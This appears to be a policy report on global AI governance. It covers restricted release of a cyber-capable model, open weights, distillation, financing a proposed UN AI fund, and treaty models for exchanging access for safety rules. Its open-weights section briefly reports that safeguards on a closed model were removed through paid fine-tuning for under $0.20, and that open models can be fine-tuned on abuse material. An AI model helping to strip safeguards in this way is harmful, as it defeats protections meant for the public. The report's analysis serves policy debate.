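### Limited release and Claude Mythos Preview

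In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview through its Project Glasswing initiative. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws, and Anthropic wanted defenders to fix important software before attackers had similar tools. The Panel reports that such models soon found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing tool. Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April, up from 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

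Access went to organisations rather than countries. The Panel mentions major technology and financial institutions and "a select coalition of global organizations", but does not say which countries' defenders took part. A government's access therefore depended on whether its own agencies or the companies that protect its systems were among the partners.

Everyone else could benefit indirectly by installing the repairs. OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Firefox have users in nearly every country, so a single fix can protect a bank in Lagos as well as one in New York. But attackers can use a published repair to find the old flaw, which puts organisations that update slowly at greater risk. Nobody outside a government is likely to check software that only that government uses. The Medicare breach began with a weakness in such a system, a statistics portal run by one Australian agency.

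Limited release gives defenders time to prepare, but perhaps not much. The Panel cites a test in which AI agents try to reproduce known security flaws. The best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year, so other developers, including some that publish their weights, may soon have models with similar skills. Until then, countries outside the group have to prepare without the tool the partners are using. Anthropic and other developers could make such periods fairer by offering access to national cybersecurity agencies. For countries without one, a trusted partner could scan government software and report the flaws privately. Either arrangement would keep the model under the developer's control.

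### The argument over open weights

Supporters of open weights first point out that no supplier can revoke them, even if the government changes in Washington or Beijing. Sensitive data can also stay in the country, local developers can adapt the models to local crops or clinics, and outside researchers can examine them.

Opponents of open weights point out that once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't switch it off, see who is using it or repair a dangerous fault in their copies. Users can also remove the safeguards. The Panel notes that offenders can fine-tune open models on child sexual abuse material, and that even small open models can become as persuasive as frontier ones. Developing countries most need open weights, but the Panel considers these countries especially exposed to misuse because they have less capacity to deal with it.

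Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open weights could make the world less safe. In Gomes's view, most countries can't train advanced models, so open weights are one of their few routes to AI that they control. If governments block that route without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to unofficial copies, smuggled chips and suppliers in places with weaker rules, leaving regulators able to see less than before. Gomes also argues that restrictions don't fix the underlying weakness, because users can strip the safeguards from closed models too. In one experiment that Gomes cites, researchers did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its paid fine-tuning service, with ten training examples and for less than $0.20.

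The prediction that restrictions push people into hiding is plausible, especially for models already in circulation, but the evidence for it is thin. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, but that shows how people evade controls on hardware. The paper also cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited AI tools. Those were public tools that an employer had banned, which is very different from a government preventing the release of a model.

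Both closed and open-weight models can lose their safeguards, but a company that sells fine-tuning of a closed model can inspect the training examples, close the customer's account and improve its checks for the next customer. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this for copies already on other people's computers.

Gomes would leave weights widely available and put the safeguards into the hardware. Chips would keep signed records of large training runs and report regularly to a licensing authority. But Gomes also points out that people can now run smaller models on ordinary computers, and that removing safeguards takes hardly any computing power. A record of large training runs would miss someone who removed a model's safeguards on a laptop. Another proposed rule would tie the most capable models to approved installations, so that nobody could copy them without permission.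 This might be sensible, but it would remove much of what makes open weights valuable. If the authority could also slow down chips that failed to report, a country's AI would again depend on someone else's approval. Gomes partly answers this by giving the job to regional bodies such as the African Union.

The paper's narrower claim, that restrictions need to come with an alternative, is its most persuasive. A government that wants to keep a dangerous model off the internet could offer other countries subsidised access to it on monitored servers. Gomes accepts that this would keep more activity visible. But the access could be withdrawn, so it can't fully replace open weights. The case for releasing models that pose little danger is strong. If a model could help someone attack a power grid, developers should test it with the safeguards removed and delay release if the results are bad, because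 they can't correct a mistake afterwards.

### Who may learn from frontier models

A developer can also learn from a closed model without seeing its weights. In distillation, the developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model on the answers. Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but it becomes contentious when the stronger model belongs to a competitor.

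Distillation is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using it to build competing products. Gomes lists distillation and other ways of extracting a model among five main threats associated with open-weight models, and suggests countermeasures such as watermarks, secure hardware and legal liability for unauthorised extraction. Secure hardware can protect a model's weights from theft but can't stop a customer from training another model on answers it has paid for.

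Measures against distillation also matter to countries that build no frontier models. If the developers of open-weight models rely on distillation to keep up, effective measures would leave a ministry in Nairobi with weaker free models. A company that limits heavy use or demands more identity checks to prevent distillation may also turn away legitimate customers, particularly in countries where it has few staff to review appeals.

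American developers have a reasonable complaint when a competitor copies abilities that cost them billions of dollars to develop, but their own use of data makes their position harder to defend. They trained their models on text by vast numbers of people, mostly without asking permission, and they now want to control what others learn from those models. A Yoruba speaker whose writing helped to train a model could reasonably ask why a Nigerian university may not use that model's answers to train another.

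Distillation could be especially useful for low-resource languages. A university could ask a frontier model to write thousands of medical dialogues in English, have people translate them into Tigrinya and correct them, and use them to train a small model that runs in a clinic without an internet connection. Whether the developer's terms allow this may depend on whether the developer considers the small model a competitor. Developers could expressly permit distillation for public services in languages that their own products serve badly. They would lose little revenue, and they should not be able to withdraw the permission for any model already in use at a clinic.

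## Paying for national AI capacity

A clinic with a free Tigrinya model and a computer to run it still needs reliable electricity, someone to repair the computer, and a health ministry that can judge whether the model's answers are safe. Governments have to pay for most of this every year, while donors usually find it easier to pay once for equipment.

### What countries need besides chips

Countries in sub-Saharan Africa average 87 blackouts a year, compared with one in North America, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* (2024). At that rate, a two-month training run without backup power would stop about 14 times. Energy is also a constraint for Lesotho, which in September 2026 became the first country to use a UN planning tool for national AI strategies. Its starting question was how to get compute when energy and water are scarce, according to the UN Office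 for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026* (2026).

Engineers who can run a GPU cluster can also find jobs abroad, so a budget that covers training but not salaries may mostly help employers in richer countries. Data work and testing both need people who speak the local language, such as nurses who can translate medical text and check a model's answers. Testing is easy to leave out of a budget because an untested system can seem to work well.

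Economists at the World Bank sum up the requirements as four Cs: connectivity, compute, context (mainly local data) and competency. They recommend "small AI" as an affordable way for developing countries to start. The list omits public institutions, but a country also needs officials who can understand a cloud contract, keep usable records and stop a system that treats people unfairly.

### A minimum for every country

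When governments adopted the Global Digital Compact in 2024, they asked UN Secretary-General Guterres for voluntary ways to finance AI capacity. His July 2025 report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (A/79/966), divides countries into five tiers and matches each tier to the kinds of funding it can realistically attract.

| Tier | Typical situation | Likely sources of money |
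|---|---|---|
| 0: nascent | No workable AI strategy, unreliable power and internet, few experts | Taxes, aid and philanthropy |
| 1: experimenters | Basic compute in universities or ministries, first pilot projects | Taxes, aid and philanthropy |
| 2: ready | A national data centre or cluster, some start-ups | Development banks, philanthropy and public-private partnerships |
| 3: enabled | Wide use of AI in business and public services | The same mix, with more private investment |
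| 4: developers | Companies that train their own large models | Private shares and loans |

Guterres wants every country in tier 0 to reach a "minimum irreducible" capacity, made up of skills, compute, data, the ability to reuse existing models, a national strategy and international cooperation. A country with this minimum could run pilot projects in public services, write better-informed laws and contribute usefully to negotiations. Many countries are still short of this. In 2024, 59% of UN member states had no national AI strategy, and among the least developed countries the share was 84%.

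The definition contains no numbers, so a government can't tell from it how many GPUs, engineers or hours of recorded speech would be enough. Testing is not one of the four core elements, though the document mentions safe experimentation. The Panel's later brief on AI capacity gives testing more weight.

Guterres also expects the minimum to be about the same size in every country at first. This makes some sense, because a small country needs a testing team and a data protection lawyer as much as a large one does. But the same $30 million grant would come to almost $3,000 per person in Tuvalu and less than 25 cents per person in Ethiopia.

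The document gives no total for what countries need. It proposes a fund of $1 billion to $3 billion to move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. It does not explain how Guterres arrived at those amounts. The UN classes 92 member states as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small island states. An equal split among all 92 over four years would give each about $2.7 million a year from a $1 billion fund, or $8.2 million a year from a $3 billion fund.

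Suppose a country received the larger amount. Renting 100 GPUs around the clock at $2 an hour each would cost $1.75 million a year. A national AI centre with 60 staff, at an assumed average cost of $50,000 each, would cost another $3 million. That leaves about $3.4 million for backup power, data, training and tests, which is tight but workable. Renting 300 GPUs instead would cost $5.3 million, and the government could no longer afford the centre.

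Guterres found that recent funding announcements were large but covered countries unevenly. In 2025, a summit in Rwanda resolved to create a $60 billion AI fund for Africa, and the European Union launched a €200 billion investment plan, mostly for Europe itself. Some of the announced funding had no identified source. Even if the African fund reached all 54 countries on the continent, 48 of the 92 vulnerable states might still get nothing from recent international, regional or philanthropic announcements. The UN's Joint Sustainable Development Goals Fund has limited AI expertise, struggles to attract private money and doesn't always pay governments directly.

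### Ways to raise and spend the money

A/79/966 contains eight financing options beyond ordinary grants. The last column of the table is an assessment of each one's main weakness.

| Option | How it works | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction contribution | Technology companies donate 0.01 to 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions | Airline ticket charge for Unitaid, a global health agency | Companies can refuse or stop |
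| Digital asset contribution | Cryptocurrency exchanges donate a small part of each transaction | None named | Income would rise and fall with the market |
| Co-financing | Development banks lend alongside the fund's grants | Existing bank projects | Adds to national debt |
| Performance-based grants | The fund pays when a country reaches agreed targets | Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria | The poorest countries can't pay first and claim later |
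| AI development bonds | Investors provide money now and donors repay them over many years | Vaccine bonds for Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Chips are out of date before donors finish paying |
| Debt swaps | Creditors cancel debt if the country spends an equivalent sum on AI | None named | Frees no money for other needs |
| Blended investment | Grants reduce the risk for private investors in local AI companies | Innovation Bridge, a scheme of two UN agencies | Needs companies with revenue |
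| Loan securitisation | International funders turn local banks' AI loans into securities, so that the banks can lend again | None named | Needs borrowers who are already repaying |

Raising $3 billion through the transaction contribution looks difficult. Companies would have to apply the top rate of 0.05% to $6 trillion of transactions, or the bottom rate of 0.01% to $30 trillion. Unitaid's ticket charge has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, or about $130 million a year, and at that pace $3 billion would take 23 years. Unitaid also had an advantage that an AI fund would lack, because governments such as France made the charge compulsory and airlines couldn't drop it after a bad quarter.

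Under the vaccine scheme, donor countries make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sells bonds against those pledges. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in the scheme's first five years. Guterres suggests using similar bonds for data centres, but donors could still be paying for a cluster's GPUs a decade after the country had replaced them. Bonds would suit power lines, buildings and university departments better, because these last long enough to justify the interest.

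Guterres also writes that debt swaps would give governments immediate relief. But if the required spending on AI equals the cancelled debt, a government that owed $20 million this year would still spend $20 million. It would be better off, because the money would stay in the country and it could make some of the payments in its own currency. However, it would have no more to spend on clinics, and a country in a debt crisis might reasonably prefer to spend the money on something other than AI.

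Guterres also proposes two cheaper measures that don't depend on a new fund. One is a platform where donors would compare plans and avoid paying for the same thing twice. The other is a service that would match offers of compute credits, courses or data with countries that want them. A few staff could probably start both within months.

### From a recommendation to a $3 billion target

The Advisory Body proposed a global fund in September 2024 to "put a floor under the AI divide". Governments did not endorse the fund in the Global Digital Compact that month, but the idea remained under discussion in A/79/966. In September 2025, when the UN launched the Dialogue in New York, Guterres promised to begin consultations on setting up the fund.

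Guterres told the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that "our target is $3 billion," adding that this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). The comparison is accurate for any company with revenue above $300 billion, such as Amazon or Apple, though neither is obliged to contribute. The target is also the top of the range in A/79/966, and that range was only an initial commitment to help the first group of countries.

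In July, Guterres said in Geneva that he would urge the General Assembly to establish the fund (L'Orient Today, *UN chief urges global AI governance*). Eleven days later, he said in Shanghai that he would soon present recommendations for it (Global Issues, *Guterres*, 2026). The fund has support from the countries it is meant to help. The South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) calls on governments to establish it, and a submission by the civil society groups CCG and GNI (2026) asks them to find suitable ways to finance it.

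On 23 November, the UN's news service still described the fund as a proposal by Guterres. As of early December 2026, no government, company or foundation appears to have publicly pledged money to it. Guterres leaves office at the end of the month, so his successor will have to decide whether to keep seeking contributions.

### How the fund could work

A/79/966 describes the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria in more detail than any other model. The Global Fund has paid out more than $65 billion in over 100 countries since 2002. That is about $2.8 billion a year, roughly the whole target for the AI fund. National committees design the programmes, independent experts review the proposals, and payments depend on results. An inspector general investigates misuse.

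An AI fund could copy most of this, but it would struggle to find equally good targets. A health fund can count the people who receive HIV treatment, which is known to save lives. Counting strategies, trained officials and GPUs wouldn't show that anyone is better off. A government could meet a target for a national strategy by hiring a consultant to write one. The fund would do better to pay for a working service, such as a crop-advice line, and require published tests of its accuracy in the languages farmers speak. It would have to pay some of the money in advance, because a country in tier 0 can't build the service and then wait for reimbursement.

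Guterres proposes a steering committee of donors, UN bodies and others, including representatives of the recipients, but he doesn't specify how many votes each would have. The health fund's board divides its 20 voting seats equally between donors and the countries and communities that receive the money, and big decisions need a two-thirds majority in each group. An AI fund would do well to adopt the same voting rules from the start, because donors rarely give up votes later. Companies that sell AI could advise the board, but they shouldn't vote on grants that their customers might spend on their products.

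Many companies would probably rather contribute computing credits than cash. Credits are useful, but a company can overstate their value. Suppose it donates $100 million of credits at a list price of $4 per GPU-hour. That buys 25 million GPU-hours, which might cost the company only $1.60 each to provide, or $40 million in total. The fund could count credits at the lowest price the company charges its large customers, and refuse any that expire within a year. It could also cap credits at perhaps a third of total contributions, because they can't be used to pay staff such as nurses and translators.

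The fund could divide half of its $3 billion equally among the 92 vulnerable states, giving each about $16 million to cover the fixed costs of a small national centre. It could award the rest on the quality of proposals, with larger grants for larger populations, which would correct some of the imbalance of giving Tuvalu as much as Ethiopia. Countries that have little AI capacity but are not officially vulnerable would lose out and would surely object.

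The plan is weakest on auditing. Guterres wants public decisions, independent evaluations and a yearly report on results, but he would publish financial reports only "in the aggregate". A journalist in Lilongwe could find out how much the fund had spent worldwide but perhaps not what Malawi's grant had bought. The fund should publish every contract above a modest size, including the price per GPU-hour, which would also help other governments negotiate.

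The Digital Solidarity Fund shows how a similar plan can fail for lack of money. Senegal's president, Abdoulaye Wade, championed the fund at a UN summit in 2003, and supporters launched it in Geneva in March 2005 to narrow the digital divide. They asked public bodies to add a clause to their technology contracts committing the supplier to donate 1% of the contract's value to the fund. The next summit, in Tunis that November, welcomed the fund but stressed that it was voluntary. Few public bodies adopted the clause, and the fund closed within about five years.

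Like the 1% clause, the proposed transaction contribution sets a simple formula that nobody has to apply. A city that used the clause might also have paid for it through higher bids, while most of the benefit went abroad. The AI contribution is a much smaller percentage and would be sought directly from companies with very large revenues, which may help. It would still be safer to secure a few large, multi-year pledges before opening an office. Even the health fund, with its long record, raised only about $11 billion of the $18 billion it sought in November 2025.

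### The network of national centres

Member states have made more progress on a part of the plan that costs them less, the Global Network of Centres for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building. The network grew out of a call by Saudi Arabia and Kenya. By February 2026, 14 countries had nominated institutions. Six are in Africa (Kenya, Ethiopia, Rwanda, Senegal, Guinea and South Africa) and five in Asia (Saudi Arabia, India, China, Vietnam and Kazakhstan). The other three are Brazil, Slovakia, and Trinidad and Tobago. By July there were more than 20. India's first centre is the engineering university IIT Madras, and Brazil offered two federal universities.

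Each centre fills in an "offer sheet" listing the services it can provide to others, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026). The centres have adopted a framework for working together and plan to write guides for countries that want to set up a centre. The network's main strength is that it doesn't have to wait for the fund. But without the fund, it can only share what its members already pay for, and a country with no suitable institution has little to offer in return.

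So far the offers are mostly training. Saudi Arabia's centre runs Women Elevate, a 26-hour online course that aims to train 25,000 women in three years. In its first year, 29,000 women registered and 6,000 from 86 countries finished. The organisers report a completion rate of 89%, but only 21% of the women who registered finished. The 89% probably refers to those who started the course, which would mean that about 6,700 did.

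Completing a course is also weak evidence that the course changed anything. A/79/966 goes further, claiming that over 87% of graduates of a German programme for policymakers "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". Individual officials don't implement national strategies, so the figure presumably refers to graduates who worked on one. Their governments may already have been writing a strategy and sent them on the course for that reason. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much the course contributed.

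Supporters of training can fairly reply that a short course is cheap and that officials who know nothing about AI will make poor choices when buying it. Kenya has already used a version of Women Elevate to train more than 300 women in its foreign ministry. If more women register than the course can take, the organisers could get much better evidence at little cost by choosing participants at random and comparing their jobs and pay a year later with those of the women who missed out.

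Duplication is another concern. The United Nations University's *UNU Global AI Network Releases 2025 Report* describes a separate network that also builds capacity and draws 72% of its members from the Global South. The ITU runs an AI Skills Coalition with 50 partners, while UNESCO and the UN Development Programme each assess countries' readiness for AI. Some overlap is harmless, such as similar courses taught in different languages, but each readiness assessment takes up the time of the same few officials. The agencies could agree on a single assessment and accept each other's results.

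### Other sources of money

Governments that need AI capacity soon are more likely to get help from a lender, a foreign government or a company than from the UN fund. These sources offer very different kinds of help, so the amounts they announce are hard to compare.

| Source | Announced amount | What a country gets |
|---|---|---|
| Development banks | No AI total in A/79/966 | Loans and some grants for digital infrastructure and public services |
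| Africa AI fund | $60 billion target | Investment in compute, data, skills and companies |
| Current AI, a partnership of governments, foundations and companies launched in Paris in 2025 | $400 million at launch, with a target of $2.5 billion over five years | Grants for public-interest data, open tools and models |
| China | No overall budget in its 2024 plan for AI capacity-building | Training, joint research and open models |
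| US exports programme, created in July 2025 | No fixed total | American chips, models and applications sold as a package, with government-backed loans |
| Microsoft | On pace to invest $50 billion in the Global South by 2030, by its own account | Mainly data centres that Microsoft owns, plus training and connectivity |

Microsoft's figure is almost 17 times the UN's target, but most of it is commercial investment, and the countries involved will pay for the computing they use. Current AI is closer to the proposed fund because it gives money to projects without expecting a return. But it concentrates on shared tools and data, so a ministry that wants to hire its first AI specialist would probably need another source of funding. Development banks can lend enough for a national power supply, but a country in tier 0 may not earn enough from AI to repay them.

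China and the United States use their programmes partly to win customers and allies. The World AI Cooperation Organization would give China's programme a permanent institution, but it has not yet shown how much money it can offer. Recipients can benefit from the competition, because a government with offers from both countries can ask for cheaper loans or better training, as long as neither supplier requires it to drop the other.

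Aid of this kind can leave a country dependent on the donor's technology. Women Elevate, for example, ends with a Microsoft certificate, and an official who has learned only Microsoft's tools will probably recommend them. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* warns that smaller and less developed countries may lack the institutions and economic strength to regulate the dominant companies. According to allAfrica, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados argued at the Bridgetown summit that a buyer's power to cut off a supplier's models in an emergency "has to be a condition of the sale".

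Many patients are better off at a clinic with a foreign system than at one with none, as donors can point out. The risk is also much smaller if the country can switch suppliers. A ministry could ask any donor to let it keep its data in a common format, to train staff on at least two suppliers' tools and to pay for one trial move to a competitor before the grant ends. If the move failed, the ministry would find out while it still had the donor's funding.

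## Why governments have not agreed, and proposals to exchange access for safety commitments

Cooperation on AI burdens some countries and benefits others. A government that reveals a dangerous flaw in one of its companies' models helps every other country but may embarrass itself, and one that gives away computing time has less left for its own universities. Some officials and researchers have therefore proposed giving countries access to AI in return for accepting monitoring and safety rules.

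### What each country gains from cooperating

Economists call something a public good, such as clean air, if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be kept from using it. People can benefit from a public good without contributing to it, so they tend to provide too little. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1983 that the size of the shortage depends on how contributions combine. In the table, x stands for each country's effort and G for the amount of the good that every country receives.

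| What the good depends on | Formula | Familiar example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weakest participant | G = min(x₁, x₂, …) | Eradicating smallpox | Keeping a dangerous model's weights from leaking |
| The sum of efforts | G = x₁ + x₂ + … | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | Collecting enough incident reports to see patterns |
| One strong provider | G = max(x₁, x₂, …) | Deflecting an asteroid | Testing a new frontier model and publishing the results |

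Suppose three countries make efforts of 10, 4 and 1 to supply a shared good. Each country receives 1 unit if supply depends on the weakest participant, 15 if it depends on the sum of their efforts, and 10 if it depends on the strongest provider. A donor who pays the weakest country to raise its effort from 1 to 2 doubles everyone's supply in the first case but adds nothing in the third.

Defence against AI-driven cyberattacks resembles smallpox eradication, because an attacker can use a badly protected computer in one country to reach others. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) cites World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. The World Bank classes about 25 countries as low-income, so most of them must have none. If a team cost $2 million a year and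 prevented $500,000 of damage at home and $5 million abroad, a poor country would lose money by paying for it, but other countries would gain even if they paid the whole bill.

In frontier testing, by contrast, one competent tester is enough for everybody, but the country with the best information may lose by sharing it. Suppose that disclosing a flaw costs the developer's home country $10 million in lawsuits, lost sales and hints to competitors, and that 100 countries, including that one, each gain $1 million from knowing. Disclosure would leave the world $90 million better off but the home country $9 million worse off. That country will keep quiet unless a rule requires disclosure or the others offer it something worth more than $9 million.

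Computing power isn't a public good, because two people can't use the same GPU-hour and the owner can easily turn users away. Sharing it is aid or trade, and somebody has to pay for every hour. But an open-weight model is a public good once it is online, and one developer can supply the whole world. This partly explains why poor countries have received many free models and very few free chips. Tanner and colleagues, summarising a July 2026 meeting of the Forum for Cooperation on AI without naming the speakers, report that participants thought China had built capacity abroad more through open models than through diplomatic commitments.

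The theory assumes that everyone wants the good, which is less true between rivals. Information about a frontier model is worth more to the United States or China if the other doesn't have it. On 24 November 2026 Guterres told the UN Security Council that commercial interests and geopolitical rivalry were driving an uncontrolled race, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In September he had warned of a "race to the bottom on AI safety", according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). A government in such a race may refuse to cooperate even when it would lose nothing by cooperating.

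### The vote to appoint the Panel

The UN's scientific panel was a good test of whether governments could agree, because it can't compel a government or company to do anything and its reports are free. The General Assembly created the panel by consensus in August 2025. But when its 40 members came up for appointment on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote.

The General Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel in principle but objected to the Russian member's links with state institutions. The remaining 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not take part.

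The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition this century. Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the United States also would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and that it thought the selection of members was not transparent enough.

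The charge that the Panel regulates AI is wrong, since the Panel doesn't even make recommendations. The charge is more reasonable as a prediction that the Panel will lead to regulation, because shared findings can lead to shared rules, and within ten months Guterres was proposing a risk framework with independent oversight. The complaint about selection is harder to assess. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, and two Americans were among those appointed, but the Assembly voted on the list as a whole and could not reject individual candidates.

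The United States seems to have opposed the Panel because of concerns about control. If it had only wanted other countries to pay, it could have let the Panel go ahead and read its reports for free. The size of the majority may overstate support for stronger measures. The Panel binds nobody, and many of the 117 countries that voted for it would probably hesitate over a proposal to send inspectors into their own data centres.

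### How the main groups see the problem

The United States presents AI as a source of growth and national strength that governments should spread through adoption and trade. Under an executive order of June 2026, the government asks developers for up to 30 days' access to some models before release, but compliance is voluntary and the order rules out mandatory licensing. At the UN's Geneva meeting in July, a White House adviser spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. American officials say they will work with "like-minded nations". In June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement on AI opportunity at a summit of Pax Silica, the US-led initiative on technology supply chains.

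China presents itself as a partner that helps other countries build their own AI and close what it calls an "intelligence gap". After the February vote, its representative asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". In July in Shanghai, where the World AI Cooperation Organization gained its first signatories, Chinese officials released an action plan covering eight areas of cooperation. According to Tanner and colleagues, Chinese AI law also addresses safety, covering misuse, malfunction and systemic risk, the same categories that the International AI Safety Report uses. The experts at the July meeting disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risks seriously before they saw much stronger evidence.

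Neither offer is very concrete yet. Pax Silica's first call for funding anticipates three agreements worth $1 million to $50 million each. Some participants questioned what it had to offer without a public roadmap. Others described the Chinese organisation as largely for show, with no Western members and few African ones. These remarks were made anonymously at a meeting organised by Western think tanks, so they are better evidence of how Western experts see the two programmes than of how recipients do.

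European governments mostly argue for independent science and common rules. Cyprus, speaking for the European Union and 15 other countries, said in February that the Panel's independence would be "essential to its legitimacy". Britain asked the Panel's members to publish how they would handle evidence and disagreements. In Geneva the EU called for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. But the EU also postponed its own rules for high-risk systems by 16 months and joined Pax Silica in June, so it is hedging as well.

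Developing countries tend to argue first for fairness. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 (the UN's main bloc of developing countries) and China, called for frameworks that "guarantee the fair inclusion of developing countries" in AI governance. Danish adds that these countries supply data, users and labour but receive little of the value. He wants technology transfer, a larger share of the proceeds for the countries where data originates, and indicators to track whether access is improving. In this view, a rich country that offers only safety rules is asking developing countries to help protect an industry whose profits go to other countries.

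The Global South does not act as a bloc on every question, though. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined Pax Silica in June, and Kenya and South Africa signed a European-led call for control of frontier models in September. Many of these governments seem to want help from whoever offers it, which is sensible for a country that can't be sure any one supplier will keep its promises.

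### Choosing between forums and keeping secrets

Diplomats call it forum-shopping when a government takes an issue to whichever body is most likely to give the answer it wants. Governments have many bodies to choose from on AI. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) cites a count of 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide in November 2025. In the second week of July 2026, Geneva hosted the Dialogue, the AI for Good summit and a UN forum on the information society on overlapping dates. A large embassy can send a specialist to each, but a small mission with one diplomat covering all of technology has to miss most of the meetings.

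Powerful governments gain the most from overlapping forums. The United States can object to the UN's role and pursue its aims through Pax Silica, while China can support the UN and also build its own organisation. Danish argues that overlapping forums with competing approaches have often pushed developing countries' priorities aside. However, small states can also choose between forums. El Salvador co-chaired the UN Dialogue that the United States opposed and joined the American initiative within the same few weeks. This would have been harder if one body controlled everything.

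A bigger problem is that nobody has to finish the work they start. In May 2026, officials updated the reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima Process, the voluntary code for AI developers. A month later, the G7's leaders adopted nine declarations at their summit in France without mentioning it in any of them.

Agreement is even harder because companies withhold details of their models for commercial and security reasons. Participants at the July meeting suggested separating what a company should tell the public from what it should tell evaluators in confidence. This would solve part of the commercial problem if foreign governments could trust the evaluators.

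It would do less about military secrecy. The American order of June sets up a classified process for deciding which frontier models it covers, so another government may not know that a model is on the list, let alone why. Diplomats have mostly dealt with this problem by excluding military AI from the Panel's mandate and the Bridgetown agenda. That makes meetings possible, but the same general-purpose model can write hospital software and a cyberweapon, so a government can refuse to discuss almost any advanced model on security grounds.

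### The nuclear exchange

The best-known trade of access for monitoring is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any, and under Article III they let the IAEA check all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for that purpose. But under Article III, members may export nuclear material or specialised equipment to states without nuclear weapons only if inspections apply. In Article VI, all members promise to pursue negotiations on disarmament.

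The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did fairly well at limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. American security guarantees and the cost of building a bomb also helped. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Iraq joined and accepted inspections but ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War.

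Many members have found the access half more disappointing. Only about 30 countries generate nuclear power, although many more have received help with radiotherapy, farming and water management. The IAEA funds inspections from its members' compulsory dues but relies mainly on voluntary contributions for technical assistance. Suppliers also became more cautious after 1974, when India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and they formed a group to coordinate export controls. In 2008 the group exempted India, which was outside the treaty, from one of its main restrictions. This gave India much of the access that other countries had accepted inspections to get.

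An AI treaty that copied this trade directly would monitor the wrong countries. A state that gives up nuclear weapons might otherwise have built them, so its neighbours are safer. Most countries, however, have no prospect of training a frontier model soon. If Ghana accepted inspections in return for GPUs, it would gain some useful computing power, but OpenAI's agents would be no less likely to break into a server in Canberra. The companies that most need monitoring are in the United States and China, which already have the computing power the trade would offer.

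The exchange could still work for countries that import many advanced chips. They could accept chip tracking and inspections of large data centres in return for a dependable supply. American and Chinese officials would need other reasons to accept monitoring, such as assurance about each other's projects or better access to foreign customers.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, may be a better model because it combined a penalty for staying out with a payment for joining. Members restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the agreement. From 1991, a fund also paid the agreed extra costs of developing countries that switched to substitutes. Every UN member state has since joined. The comparison has limits, because chemical companies could sell the substitutes at a profit, and no equally convenient replacement exists for a risky AI model.

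### Versions of the exchange for AI

In a benefit-sharing scheme, countries that adopt agreed safety rules receive computing time, model access or a share of the income from AI. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed a version called Chips for Peace in 2024. The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI widely and coordinate to stop outsiders from undercutting them. This avoids the main fault of a scheme copied from the nuclear model because the suppliers accept rules too. Its weakness is that the suppliers also decide who can join and how much to share. The certification system that Trager and colleagues proposed would allow only countries with adequate regulators to buy advanced chips. It ties access to rules more firmly, but relies more on penalties than on rewards.

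A second approach requires companies to accept safety rules in return for access to customers. According to allAfrica, President Macron argued in a video message to the Bridgetown summit that market access should depend on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call, the November declaration on AI safety. This would focus monitoring on the firms that build frontier models, wherever they are based. The EU's AI Act already works similarly, since foreign developers must follow it to serve European customers.

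Small countries would struggle to enforce purchasing conditions, as they would national reporting laws, because a company could stop selling to a market like Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 people. They could solve this by adopting the same conditions as larger countries. The conditions also need to be specific. The Paris Call is so vague that a company could agree to all its principles and change very little. A requirement to report break-ins to the affected country within 24 hours would be much more useful.

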